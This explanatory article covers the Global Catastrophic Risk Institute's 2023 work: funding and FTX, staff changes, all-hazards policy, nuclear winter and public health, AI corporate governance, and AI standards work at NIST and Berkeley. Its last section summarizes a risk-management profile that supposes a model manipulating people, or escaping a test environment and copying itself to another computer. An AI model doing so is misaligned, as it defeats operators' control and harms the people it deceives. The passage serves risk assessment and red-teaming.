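# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2023

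## GCRI at the start of 2023

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that studies threats to human civilization together instead of one at a time. These threats include nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). Seth Baum, its executive director, and Tony Barrett, its director of research until 2024, founded it in 2011. The core team has never had more than five people, and early in 2023 it was down to the two founders.

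GCRI defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that could significantly harm or destroy human civilization at the global scale. This includes disasters that a large part of humanity would survive. Writers on "existential risk", a narrower term, concentrate on human extinction and on losses from which humanity could never recover. GCRI reviewed *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. The review praised Ord's scholarship but criticized his focus on the most extreme scenarios and his strong belief in civilization's resilience, according to GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022). This disagreement matters in practice because anyone who doubts that civilization would recover from a lesser catastrophe has more reason to spend money preventing one.

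AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. Two GCRI papers in the institute's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) show the range. One examined certification, which shows outsiders that an AI system, or the group that made it, has met some performance standard. The other covered how managers, workers, investors, the media and governments can push corporations to develop AI in the public interest. In *AMA*, a December 2021 question session on the discussion forum of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), Baum said he thought the subject was urgent because governments were then setting AI policy. Policies, once set, may stay largely intact for a long time, he added.

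### Founding, mission and money

GCRI began as a conversation between Barrett and Baum at the 2010 annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, according to GCRI's *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*. The society is the leading academic and professional body for the study of risk, and GCRI is still active in it.

GCRI's founders first planned to lead a large community of people working on catastrophic risk and to do some research on the side. After three years, Baum (2015) told supporters in *February Newsletter* that the community building had gone well but the research had "simply gone farther", so GCRI would concentrate on its own research. He rewrote its mission, which was now to "develop the best ways to confront humanity's gravest threats". He also announced a flagship project, the Integrated Assessment, to study all the risks together and find which actions would reduce them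 most. By the end of 2022, Baum was thinking about shifting effort away from research and toward the public.

GCRI is legally a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a registered charity that acts as a fiscal sponsor, taking in smaller projects so that donations to them are tax-deductible.

Much of the money has come from a few sources. Gordon Irlam, an individual donor, gave $250,000 for AI work and another $250,000 a year later for 2020, as GCRI announced at the time. He reasoned that technical researchers may find ways to make highly capable AI safe, but that much then depends on whether anyone listens to them. He funded further AI projects in late 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival, had given nearly $450,000 in total by June 2022, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*.

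These sums are large for GCRI, whose annual budget was about $350,000 at the end of 2022. A single gift on the scale of Irlam's would cover about 70 percent of a year's budget. Earmarked money also shapes what a small team works on. GCRI's selling point is breadth, but in 2021, when Irlam was funding AI research, all nine of its publications were about AI.

### The case for breadth

Baum argues for studying the risks together because they affect one another, and gave several examples in the 2021 question session. Nuclear power helps with climate change but can increase the risk from nuclear weapons, as in the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. Nuclear explosives might deflect an incoming asteroid, yet a program to prepare them could make nuclear war more likely. A specialist can therefore lower one risk and raise another without noticing. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum gave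 this as the reason siloed work "can even be counterproductive". Some of the links are helpful, since better relations between countries, or a civilization more able to absorb shocks, would reduce many of the risks.

Lessons from one risk also carry over to others. Baum borrowed a distinction from the theory of collective action between problems that a single best effort can solve, such as deflecting an asteroid, and problems that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The distinction helps in judging whether a few well-placed people could make a difference. Baum's interest in how corporations govern AI likewise grew out of his earlier work on climate policy, the subject of his doctorate.

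The approach has drawbacks, and Baum was fairly open about them. Asked about neglected research on biosecurity, he replied that he was "less at the forefront of the literature" and had few suggestions. He also called himself less qualified on the technical side of AI safety. Two to five people cannot keep up with the research on every threat to civilization. Looking back in 2024, Baum described a field more interested in targeted work on specific risks, though he took full responsibility for GCRI's small size. The argument from interactions is strongest where two risks plainly trade off, as with the asteroid explosives, but it is less clear that someone drafting a standard for AI companies needs to know much about asteroids.

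### The news of 2022

GCRI ended 2022 with nine new publications, as many as the year before, and enough reserves to operate through early 2024. Baum described the year's research as heavily focused on AI risk and related ethics, but only one of the nine publications dealt with AI to any extent. It surveyed the value that people place on nonhuman things, from ecosystems to technology. The usual delay between research and publication may explain the mismatch.

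One of the other papers examined six natural threats and argued that earlier theoretical work had understated the danger from events such as volcanic eruptions. Another studied what makes a good refuge in a pandemic by comparing China and Western Australia, two very different places that had mostly kept COVID-19 out for two years. It found that both had centralized political authority and the capacity to isolate themselves. Four of the nine were written for readers outside academic journals: an article on the odds of nuclear war for BBC Future, a piece on space policy for the Royal United Services Institute (a British defence think tank), and two posts on the effective altruism forum, about Ukraine and climate change.

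GCRI drifted toward a wider audience because Russia's invasion of Ukraine in late February 2022 made the possibility of nuclear war a daily news topic. GCRI condemned the invasion, and its staff published a series of analyses on social media and talked to journalists about them. Extreme weather that summer made climate change front-page news. Late in the year, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid allegations of fraud.

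FTX had funded a good deal of work on catastrophic risk. The New York Times reported that it had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, a figure that *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* also cites. GCRI received none of this money. In a statement on the ethics of funding, GCRI disclosed that it had sent a proposal to the FTX Future Fund, the company's philanthropic arm, in March 2022 and that the fund had rejected it. In September, someone approached GCRI about another project with FTX money, and GCRI declined because the project was a poor fit. The staff had not considered at any point whether FTX was an appropriate source of funding.

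They thought afterwards that they should have. Cryptocurrency was volatile and had links to crime, and US prosecutors had already charged an earlier crypto donor to the field, Ben Delo, with failing to prevent money laundering. If the March proposal had succeeded, GCRI would have been freezing the funds and preparing to return them, as some of its colleagues were doing. In its statement, GCRI also warned that disreputable donors can harm other people by using gifts to good causes to clean up their reputations and carry on as before. It promised to favor funders without such problems and to scrutinize each one in proportion to the size of the gift. It also promised to decline money that posed significant risks, which could be expensive because it depends on a few large donors, but admitted that it had no formula for deciding when to do so.

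These events inclined Baum to make public engagement a larger part of GCRI's work. He called this his "current sentiment" in GCRI's annual report and had made no definite decision. The public was suddenly hearing about catastrophic risk and, with FTX, about the institutions and communities that work on it. The field had grown, but very few people in it spoke to the public, and fewer still could explain a breaking event and suggest what to do about it. GCRI covered every risk, so it could comment on whichever one came up next.

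The argument is weakest where it assumes that more voices would reduce the risk. Baum claimed only that more commentary "could help to motivate wider action", and he offered no evidence that it had done so over Ukraine. During 2021, GCRI staff had also interviewed people about when to raise artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, with policymakers. Warnings might lead governments to act, but they might also prompt some group to build the technology without adequate safeguards, and GCRI had not settled the question by the end of that year. That worry applies much less to nuclear weapons, which governments already have. Baum also expected a higher profile to bring online harassment, and thought GCRI might be able to handle it.

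### Plans for 2023

Baum set out the plans for 2023 under GCRI's usual four headings and called them more open-ended than those of the previous two years.

Research had traditionally been GCRI's main activity, but that might change. GCRI would continue its existing projects, including the AI work that Irlam had funded, and would take on new ones only selectively, preferring valuable projects that it was uniquely qualified to do.

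GCRI planned to make outreach a significantly larger share of its work. Baum envisioned using popular and social media, with an emphasis on practical solutions, both general ones and ones tied to events such as the war in Ukraine. GCRI would also continue its outreach to policymakers, including its participation in AI standards work.

As part of its community support work, GCRI would keep helping newcomers to the field, through its yearly advising and fellowship programs or in another format. It would also keep assisting other organizations that help newcomers, and it would offer leadership through official statements on matters that concern the field.

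Under the last heading, organization development, GCRI mostly promised to keep thinking about how the landscape of catastrophic risk was changing and whether its turn to outreach made the best use of its abilities.

None of the four had a target or a deadline. That was reasonable for a team reacting to the news, but it makes it hard to judge whether GCRI met its plans.

### Two departures and two statements

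Staff departures soon complicated these plans. Robert de Neufville, the director of communications, had left in December 2021, which brought the team down from its peak of five. In his report for 2022, Baum announced that Andrea Owe was leaving as well. Owe, an ethicist, had first come to GCRI as an intern in 2018 and joined the staff in 2021. She wrote about the moral standing of animals, ecosystems and machines, and her work for GCRI produced six publications. Baum still listed McKenna Fitzgerald's mentoring of newcomers among GCRI's continuing activities, but she too had left by some point in January 2023. Fitzgerald had joined in 2020 as project manager and research assistant and risen to deputy director. She had also led a survey of the world's artificial general intelligence projects and helped run the advising program.

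The loss affected the activity that Baum wanted to expand. Of the thirteen talks and panels that GCRI listed for 2022, Owe and Fitzgerald gave five and Baum gave the other eight. Barrett, the remaining colleague, was doing part of his AI policy work through posts at two other organizations. GCRI later called 2023 a "relatively quiet year", which is unsurprising given its smaller staff.

In January 2023 GCRI published a statement on the demographic diversity of its team. GCRI wrote that with Fitzgerald and Owe gone, the team consisted "exclusively of White males from very similar backgrounds", and that it was not happy about this. Its reasons included a practical one, that people with different perspectives complement one another and so improve the work. Hiring was the obvious remedy, but Baum had written only weeks earlier that GCRI was not looking for money to expand.

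Soon after, GCRI issued a second statement, on race and intelligence, in response to a "troubling new incident" within the field involving the idea that racial differences have a genetic basis. GCRI called that idea very harmful and scientifically dubious. It opened the statement by declaring its opposition to racism, "full stop", and cited its statement of June 2020, made during the protests over the killing of George Floyd and others, which had argued that racism is important in its own right and also bears on global catastrophic risk.

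The subject and timing of GCRI's opening lines, which name nobody, point to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose writing did much to establish the study of existential risk. Bostrom had just published an apology for an email containing a racial slur that he had sent to a mailing list 26 years earlier. He wrote that he completely repudiated the email and that it did not represent his views, then or now. The apology itself caused further offense because Bostrom also asked whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, and left the question to people with more relevant knowledge. One contributor to the forum thread *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* read that passage as a dog whistle and the whole letter as damage control.

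Neither of GCRI's statements seems to have drawn a published reply. Other institutions responded to the Bostrom affair independently. That January, the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford, added a note to its diversity page, *Embracing diversity*, that condemned all forms of racism and backed a statement by the university's philosophy faculty.

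## The two papers of 2023: policy across all risks, and public health in a nuclear winter

GCRI produced two research papers in 2023, according to a liveforever.club summary of its annual report. With only Baum and Barrett left on the staff, both papers depended on outside contributors. Rumtin Sepasspour, a former Australian government official, wrote a technical report on policies that reduce several catastrophic risks at once. Andreas Vilhelmsson, who works on occupational and environmental medicine at Lund University in Sweden, wrote *Public health and nuclear winter* (2023) with Baum. It covers the severe cooling that smoke from a large nuclear war could cause, and what health institutions should do about it.

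GCRI's *Publications* list includes a few more articles dated 2023. They include the studies of natural threats and pandemic refuges, which GCRI had already counted among its 2022 publications.

### The argument for all-hazards policy

Sepasspour had worked in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and as an intelligence analyst in its Department of Defence, according to his profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. GCRI appears to have made him one of its 12 fellows in 2021, an honor for people who had collaborated with the institute.

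Sepasspour applies GCRI's usual case for studying global catastrophic risks together to government policy. Measures against different risks can also reinforce one another, according to GCRI's short summary, *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*. But governments tend to make policy for one risk at a time, so they miss chances to reduce several together. Sepasspour instead proposes an "all-hazards" approach, a term that emergency planners use for preparations meant to work in any disaster.

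He took the argument to a wider audience on November 24, 2023, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other threats to humanity. In *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, Sepasspour (2023) emphasized causes. He wrote that nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, advanced technologies and space weather have common drivers, including competition between countries, economic growth and new technology, even though they look like separate problems, and that tackling them involves similar challenges.

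The war in Ukraine shows how one driver can affect several risks, so a government with a separate team for each risk would have several teams studying the same war. In its March 2022 newsletter, GCRI judged that the Russian invasion mattered most for the risk of nuclear war, but also had implications for climate change, pandemics and AI. Some of these implications came from the fighting and others from the accompanying shift in world politics.

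Common causes are still the weaker part of the case. No government is likely to give up economic growth to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and growth also pays for vaccines and grain stores. Rivalry between countries is a better target, but diplomats have tried to reduce it for centuries without needing a theory of catastrophic risk. The all-hazards idea is more useful in practice where one affordable measure helps against several threats.

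A food reserve is a simple example. Vilhelmsson and Baum propose stockpiles of food, water and medicine for a nuclear winter, and they note that preparedness of this kind would also help in other catastrophes, including climate change. Large volcanic eruptions can cool the planet abruptly too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reserve costs $100 million and is worth $40 million as protection against nuclear winter, $40 million against volcanic cooling and $40 million against crop failures from climate change. Three offices that each handled one of these threats would all turn it down, because each would see $40 million of benefit for $100 million of spending. A government that added up the benefits would get $120 million and build the reserve. (The addition works only if the three disasters are unlikely to strike together, since people can eat the food only once.)

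### The case for handling risks separately

Many useful measures help against only one risk. A food reserve will not stop a nuclear war or make an AI system safe, and people who negotiate limits on warheads need different knowledge from those who design vaccines. Vilhelmsson and Baum look for overlaps between their subject and research on armed conflict and global warming, but conclude that nuclear winter "will require some dedicated attention" and people trained for its particular difficulties. Their conclusion is part of the case against relying too heavily on GCRI's other paper, which covers policy across all risks.

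International law gives some support to each side. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the rules that bear on global catastrophe. They found clusters of dedicated regulation for nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, climate change and pandemics, but considered the effectiveness of these rules often questionable. For asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, catastrophic uses of AI and several other dangers, they found more gaps than effective policy. A defender of specialized policy can reply that a weak treaty on one threat is better than almost no policy, which is the situation for the neglected threats. Rhodes and Kemp favor policies that address several risks and drivers.

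GCRI objects that single-risk policy misses opportunities to act on several risks together. A government could agree and still keep all its specialists, so the disagreement is about how much money and staff to move to shared work. The estimates above for the food reserve were invented. Settling the disagreement would require real ones, which are hard to produce for events that have rarely or never happened.

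Comparing measures across risks also requires deciding which risks to include, because a risk left out at the start will be missing from any later ranking. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, examined national governments' risk assessments. They thought the most important steps in an all-hazards assessment were to win public and expert acceptance of the key assumptions and to include every salient risk. A government should do both before it ranks the risks and considers where to spend money.

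### The 2022 Act and RAND's assessment

The United States had begun to look at these risks together before Sepasspour's report came out. Senators introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (U.S. Senate, 2022) on June 23, 2022. The resulting law, now in the U.S. Code as *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with senior representatives of other officials, including the president's national security adviser, the director of the White House science office and the Secretary of State.

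Congress asked for an assessment of six areas, which the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) lists in a commentary on the result: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Space weather (solar storms and similar disturbances that can damage power grids and satellites) is on Sepasspour's list but not on this one. Yet Congress defined the threats broadly enough to cover "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", and a bad enough solar storm would seem to qualify. Boyd and Wilson's warning about the list applies here.

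The Department of Homeland Security assigned the assessment to a research center that RAND, a large American policy research organization, runs for the department. RAND announced the finished study in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, a newsletter of October 31, 2024. The assessment does not necessarily reflect the department's official opinion.

RAND (2024) came close to Sepasspour's view on common causes, identifying factors that affect all six risks. Technology creates new dangers but also offers protection. Governance is often missing, immature or uncoordinated, and failures of individual and social development add to instability. RAND also found that interactions among the risks influence the chance of a catastrophe. But the six threats differ in how much of the world they would affect and how well scientists understand them, so RAND advised managing each risk according to the nature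 of the hazard. This suggests that a government should study the risks together but do much of the work on them separately.

The similarity is not evidence that GCRI influenced Congress or RAND. The Act came first, and others were making much the same argument in 2023. That September, *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) called for governing the drivers that global catastrophes share. Its publishers included the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction and the International Science Council, both of which have far more reach than GCRI. Sepasspour also continued to make the argument. In an August 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), he and Courtney Tee argued against managing global threats separately and defended the "slow, and at times boring work of risk governance".

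### How smoke could lead to famine

No single kind of institution is responsible for addressing nuclear winter. Vilhelmsson and Baum believe it gets too little attention because it is "not exactly a defense issue", and not exactly an environmental or health issue either. In their article, published online in June 2023 in the Journal of Public Health Policy, they ask the health profession to help address it.

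Nuclear explosions over cities and industrial areas start very large fires, and some of the smoke may rise into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the clouds. Smoke there stays up for several years because no rain falls to wash it out and the air mixes only slowly with the air below. It spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight, which cools the surface.

Strictly, nuclear winter means cooling so severe that summers become as cold as winters. Vilhelmsson and Baum use a looser definition that includes milder cooling, reduced rainfall and damage to the ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground.

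Researchers in the 1980s showed that nuclear winter could be catastrophic under plausible scenarios for a nuclear war. More recent studies used climate models developed for global warming and found catastrophic environmental change even after relatively small wars. Other researchers fed such results into crop models and estimated losses large enough to cause a global famine. Vilhelmsson and Baum write that billions of lives may be at risk, many of them in countries that took no part in the war.

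Hunger and the breakdown of ordinary services would cause illness. Wrecked sanitation and contaminated water spread disease, and earlier writers have suggested that plague, typhus, malaria, dysentery and cholera could all break out. Trade, transport, energy and finance would be failing at the same time, making it harder to deliver food and medicine. New Zealand and certain other island nations in the Southern Hemisphere would fare better because of milder cooling and their social and geographic advantages.

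### How uncertain it is

Nobody knows how likely a nuclear war is. Experts disagree even about past crises, including how close the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came to nuclear war. GCRI built a model of the probability in 2018. *Public Health and Nuclear Winter*, GCRI's summary of the new article, cites that model as a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the article itself gives no numerical probability.

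Vilhelmsson and Baum call the severity of a nuclear winter "deeply uncertain" for two reasons. First, a war could involve anything from one warhead to the entire arsenals of all sides, and people could endure the winter after a small war fairly well. Second, people might respond constructively or badly, and there is no past nuclear winter to judge from.

Both reasons concern human behavior. The physical science is uncertain too, as the authors acknowledge elsewhere in the article, and other writers give this more weight. *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (2023), an essay from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, starts from what it calls "legitimate scientific uncertainty" about how severe the winter would be. It describes a "disturbing dissonance" between scientists who insist that the threat is dire and a US government that has ignored them. The essay rejects uncertainty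 as an excuse for ignoring them, and draws a comparison with how uncertainty about climate change delayed policy for years. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023), a history of the subject for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, likewise concludes that the consequences of using nuclear weapons had remained incidental to nuclear policy for forty years.

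### A research agenda for public health

Climate and crop scientists have done most of the research on nuclear winter, and they can estimate how much food would be lost. They are less able to say who would fall ill, where, and from what. Vilhelmsson and Baum think public health researchers could help answer these questions, since they already study how global warming affects clean air, safe water, food and shelter. The usual methods will not work well because they rely on data from past cases. Volcanic eruptions have caused abrupt cooling, but none has caused comparable cooling since global public health systems were established.

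The authors propose four lines of work. The most ambitious would adapt the Global Burden of Disease study, a systematic count of illness and death from every cause that the World Bank commissioned in the 1990s. Researchers already use it to measure the toll of wars. For nuclear winter, they would link it to the climate and crop models to estimate the smoke and cooling from a given war scenario, then the lost harvests, and finally the deaths and disease. They could then compare the result with the burden of familiar health problems.

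Another proposal is to forecast epidemics, as health agencies do for influenza, by adapting work on climate change and pollution. A third is to borrow from attribution science, which estimates how much of the world's illness is due to global warming. Some of the same harms, such as malnutrition and infectious disease, would occur in a nuclear winter. The analogy is imperfect because researchers can check a warming model against decades of observations but have no such observations of a nuclear winter. The last proposal is to map the effects, which would depend on which countries were hit, how the smoke circulated and where crops grow.

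All four would produce estimates based on other estimates. If the climate models overestimate the cooling, a death count based on them will be too high, however good the epidemiology. The work could still be useful for comparing preparations. A model might show that clean water would save more lives in a certain region than extra vaccines, and that result could hold across a wide range of assumptions about the smoke.

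### What health institutions could do

Public health has long addressed nuclear weapons, but most of that work concerns the explosions themselves. Reports from the World Health Assembly in 1983 and the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1984 covered local effects, and a common conclusion in such work is that these are so extreme that no medical response may be possible. Vilhelmsson and Baum argue that nuclear winter is different because people far from the explosions could survive it, especially if they had prepared. Countries that escaped attack would still have working hospitals and health agencies, so the authors want these institutions involved from the start.

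The first measure the authors propose is stockpiling. Supplies are of little use without people to distribute them, so the authors also want training for emergency workers and help for communities to build their own ability to recover. They cite a Cold War precedent, the emergency hospitals that civil defense planners set up in rural areas less likely to be hit. Health experts could also join debates on arms control and peace. The authors note that health institutions support the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but say that its merits are "not straightforward" given countries' security concerns and other disarmament efforts.

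Vilhelmsson and Baum's most specific request is that the WHO resume its work on nuclear weapons, explicitly include nuclear winter, and publish a new report with regular updates. A 1987 WHO report discussed the effects of nuclear war on climate and nutrition, but by 2023 the organization's website mentioned nuclear winter only in archived documents from the 1980s. The WHO's latest report on the health effects of nuclear weapons dated from 1995. Vilhelmsson and Baum welcome a study of the environmental effects of nuclear war that the US National Academies were then carrying out for Congress, but think the WHO is better placed to coordinate health agencies around the world.

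Vilhelmsson and Baum put the current effort by public health at "approximately zero". That seems fair for preparing to live through a nuclear winter, although health professionals had written about nuclear war. *Nuclear war and public health* (Boulton and Dunn, 2019) covered preparedness and protection and argued for prevention. Abbasi and co-authors (2023) published a statement, *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, in Public Health Reviews. Vilhelmsson and Baum agree that prevention is best, but they doubt that the world can count on it because they expect nuclear arsenals to grow over the next decade. They therefore want several lines of defense.

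The nuclear winter paper leaves open how much to spend, calling the question beyond its scope, but ends by declaring that the world "cannot afford not to" prepare. Near-total neglect is a good reason for cheap first steps such as a WHO report or a research program. It is a much weaker reason for stockpiles large enough to feed a country for years, which would compete with vaccination and other health programs that save lives now. Stockpiles would be easier to justify if they also protected against other disasters, so the case for them depends more on Sepasspour's argument than the case for the first steps does.

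Preparation might also affect nuclear strategy, which the article does not discuss. Johns Hopkins APL argues that governments must weigh the risk of a catastrophic winter against the possible harm to strategy from acknowledging the problem and trying to reduce its effects. A country's threat of a massive strike may become less believable to its enemies once it admits that the smoke would starve its own people. In 2015 Baum had written about "winter-safe deterrence", the idea of deterring enemies without risking a nuclear winter, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a debate about it. That year he also surveyed ways to confront nuclear winter, including what ordinary citizens could do by raising awareness and giving money. The 2023 article brought the subject to public health professionals, who could act on it without first settling the argument about deterrence.

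### Climate policy close to home

GCRI's other public work outside AI in 2023 was more local. It included contact with policymakers, commentary articles, and public talks on urban design and climate change, according to the summary on liveforever.club. GCRI's list of publications has only one popular article dated 2023, which Baum wrote for The Jersey Journal in January. He argued that widening the Turnpike Extension, a stretch of highway in New Jersey, would be bad for the environment even if drivers switched to electric cars. Less than two weeks earlier, he had written in City Limits, a New York news outlet, that the city's housing plans must address both affordability and climate change.

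## AI governance work during 2023

GCRI published very little on AI governance in 2023. It lists only two AI items with that date, both short comments by Baum and Owe on extending AI ethics to the environment and the wider universe, and both carry 2022 identifiers. The rest of its AI governance work was mostly on standards, plus advice to newcomers, about half of whom wanted careers in AI governance. Barrett's standards work was the most substantial, but he did it through the University of California, Berkeley. One of the year's three Fellows was also studying the psychology of AI governance with GCRI.

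### Who can influence an AI company

GCRI's main paper on AI companies, *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, dates from 2021. In it, Cihon, Schuett and Baum identified nine types of people and groups who can change how a company develops or uses AI. They rejected the view that a company should aim only to maximize profits for shareholders.

| Actor | Main means of influence |
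|---|---|
| Managers | Set policies, review projects, create oversight committees |
| Workers | Design the systems; press managers through letters, leaks and walkouts |
| Investors | Vote on resolutions, replace the board, sell shares, sue |
| Business partners and competitors | Use contracts and market power; compete for customers and reputation |
| Industry consortia | Develop best practices and standards; lobby governments |
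| Nonprofit organizations | Do research, run campaigns, build coalitions |
| The public | Choose products; support or oppose public policies |
| The media | Investigate and publicize what companies do |
| Governments | Regulate, buy AI products, support informal standards |

Several of these actors played a part in Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project to classify the content of drone video with AI. In 2018 someone, probably a Google worker, leaked the company's role to the news site Gizmodo. The leak made it easier for other workers to speak out, since none of them had to break the story. More than 3,000 employees signed an open letter against the project, and the press covered their protest. Management then announced that Google would leave Maven and publish principles for its future defense work.

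Workers at other companies tried much the same thing that year and failed, even when many took part. Microsoft employees asked their company to drop its bid for a military cloud computing contract, but it went ahead. Hundreds of Amazon employees objected to selling facial recognition to the police, without success at the time. About 6,000 signed a letter against using AI for oil extraction, backed by a shareholder resolution, but Amazon's management did not stop that either.

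Cihon, Schuett and Baum put more weight on how receptive managers are and how hard the workers are to replace. They warned that AI engineers, who had power in 2021 because they were scarce, could lose it if universities trained more of them or demand fell. Investors had less power than their legal position suggests. Alphabet's founders held a majority of the votes but not of the shares, and a proposal for a board committee on societal risk failed partly because the founders did not support it.

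The paper also predicted that the press would cover products already in use more than early research, and would give less coverage to extreme risks without precedent. This is a serious limitation for GCRI, because a global catastrophe caused by AI would have no precedent. It is also much harder to interest the press in a flaw in how a laboratory tests an unreleased model than in the objection to Maven, which readers could grasp from a headline.

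The survey is more useful for learning what actions are possible than for choosing among them, because it does not evaluate how effective they are. GCRI acknowledged this in its summary, although it judged that management can often be especially influential. It also corrected the paper's false claim that corporate AI researchers publish more than academic ones, when in fact they publish substantially less.

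Standards depend less on publicity. An industry body describes good practice in a standard, and a government that has legislated only broad principles can rely on the standard for the details. Regulators and courts sometimes accept compliance with a standard as sufficient, which gives companies a reason to follow it. A weak standard can therefore protect a careless company, so its wording matters.

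### What Baum and Barrett wanted from NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI, and it has four parts, which NIST calls functions. Under "Map", an organization works out what a system is for and what could go wrong. Under "Measure", it tests for those risks and tracks them, and under "Manage", it decides what to do about them. "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities that support the other three.

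GCRI sent NIST its own comments in 2021, at the planning stage. Baum used them to ask NIST to put risks to society "front and center" and to mention catastrophic risks explicitly. Catastrophic risks might come from AI in critical infrastructure, from the most advanced general systems, or from deliberate misuse. He also wanted organizations to consider future systems and update their risk analyses at least once a year.

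Baum suggested a standard formula in which risk equals the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, including harm to society. In a hypothetical example, a company's AI has a 10 percent chance each year of a fault that costs the company $1 million, and a 0.1 percent chance of one that does $1 billion of damage to the public. The first risk comes to $100,000 a year and the second to $1 million, so the rarer fault deserves more attention. But if the company counts only its own losses, and could lose at most $50 million before going bankrupt, the second risk comes to $50,000 a year and ranks below the first.

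Baum conceded that many AI developers would be poorly equipped to estimate the probabilities of new or rare events. He thought they might be better at judging specific factors that make an accident more likely or more severe, and suggested that NIST do research to fill the gaps in knowledge.

Barrett worked on the framework through Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. In a forum comment, Barrett called the framework and related standards his main focus, particularly where they concerned catastrophic risks. GCRI described itself as supporting an outreach effort that Barrett led in his roles at the Berkeley center and at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate nonprofit. The comments that he and his colleagues sent to NIST therefore belong to Berkeley. Their first submission already covered global catastrophes alongside democracy, security and human rights, according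 to CITRIS's *NIST's AI risk management framework should address key societal-scale risks*. (CITRIS is a University of California technology research institute.)

The group's fourth set of comments, UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), asked NIST in part to keep the draft's statement that where catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organization has sufficiently reduced them. Barrett and his colleagues cited as precedent an older NIST guide to risk assessment, which already had a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect".

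They also wanted organizations to look for ways people might misuse a system and for beneficial uses its developers had not planned. They wanted to change a phrase about showing that a "deployed product" is safe, because readers could take it to mean that testing can wait until after release. They objected to a revision that narrowed the guidance from all the risks an organization had listed to only the most significant ones, since several smaller problems may be cheap to fix.

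The group proposed a question for the accompanying playbook about what perverse behavior a system's objectives might encourage. Their example was a social media algorithm that meets its goal of keeping users engaged but does harm because it learns to show them extremist content.

NIST's final text keeps the passage about stopping when catastrophic risks are present. It refers to showing the safety of a system "to be deployed", which is close to the Berkeley group's suggested wording, and it calls for organizations to document potentially beneficial uses. The group had less success on the narrowing of the guidance, because the final version calls for planned responses only to risks an organization considers a high priority. Many others also commented, so these matches do not prove that the Berkeley letter caused them.

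The passage about stopping is also weaker than it sounds, because NIST leaves each organization to set its own level of acceptable risk. The advice applies only if a company decides that its own product is potentially catastrophic, and the company may lose a great deal of money by doing so.

NIST added a companion document for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) in July 2024. A year later, the Trump administration recommended in its AI Action Plan that the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion be removed, but did not list catastrophic risk among the topics to remove.

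### Berkeley's profile for general-purpose AI

The framework is general because it covers every kind of AI, from spam filters to large language models. Barrett and his Berkeley colleagues tried to be more specific about the most dangerous systems. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed practices for addressing catastrophic risks in AI standards, and it was revised in February 2023 to fit the finished framework.

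Their larger project that year was a "profile", which adapts the framework to one class of systems. This one covers general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, and is mainly for developers of such models. In *Future Proof?*, a talk given that October, Barrett (2023) reported that more than 70 people had contributed comments. The team had also tried the draft guidance on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Version 1.0 came out in November.

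Under the profile, developers should decide in advance which risks would be unacceptable, then look for ways the system could cause severe harm. The same error could appear in many important places at once because they all rely on the same model. A model could also manipulate people, or its operators could lose control of it, for instance because it can escape a closed test environment and copy itself to another computer. Developers should have testers attack the system to find such problems, then go back over all of these steps before each major decision to continue, invest or release.

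This partly fixes the weakness in NIST's passage about stopping, because a company that has written down its limits in advance will find it harder to move them later. But the company still chooses those limits itself, and the Berkeley team wanted governments to address this. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, published in Tech Policy Press, they called for mandatory standards, including criteria for unacceptable risk, and for regulators with the authority and money to enforce them.

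Barrett acknowledged that the profile left some problems unresolved. Best practices were still developing, and nobody had effective ways to check some important properties, such as whether people can understand why a model behaves as it does. He advised recording those gaps as risks and avoiding safety measures that depend on those properties. Open release was another hard case. It can help make a system safe for its users, but it also helps people who want to misuse it, and a developer cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded.

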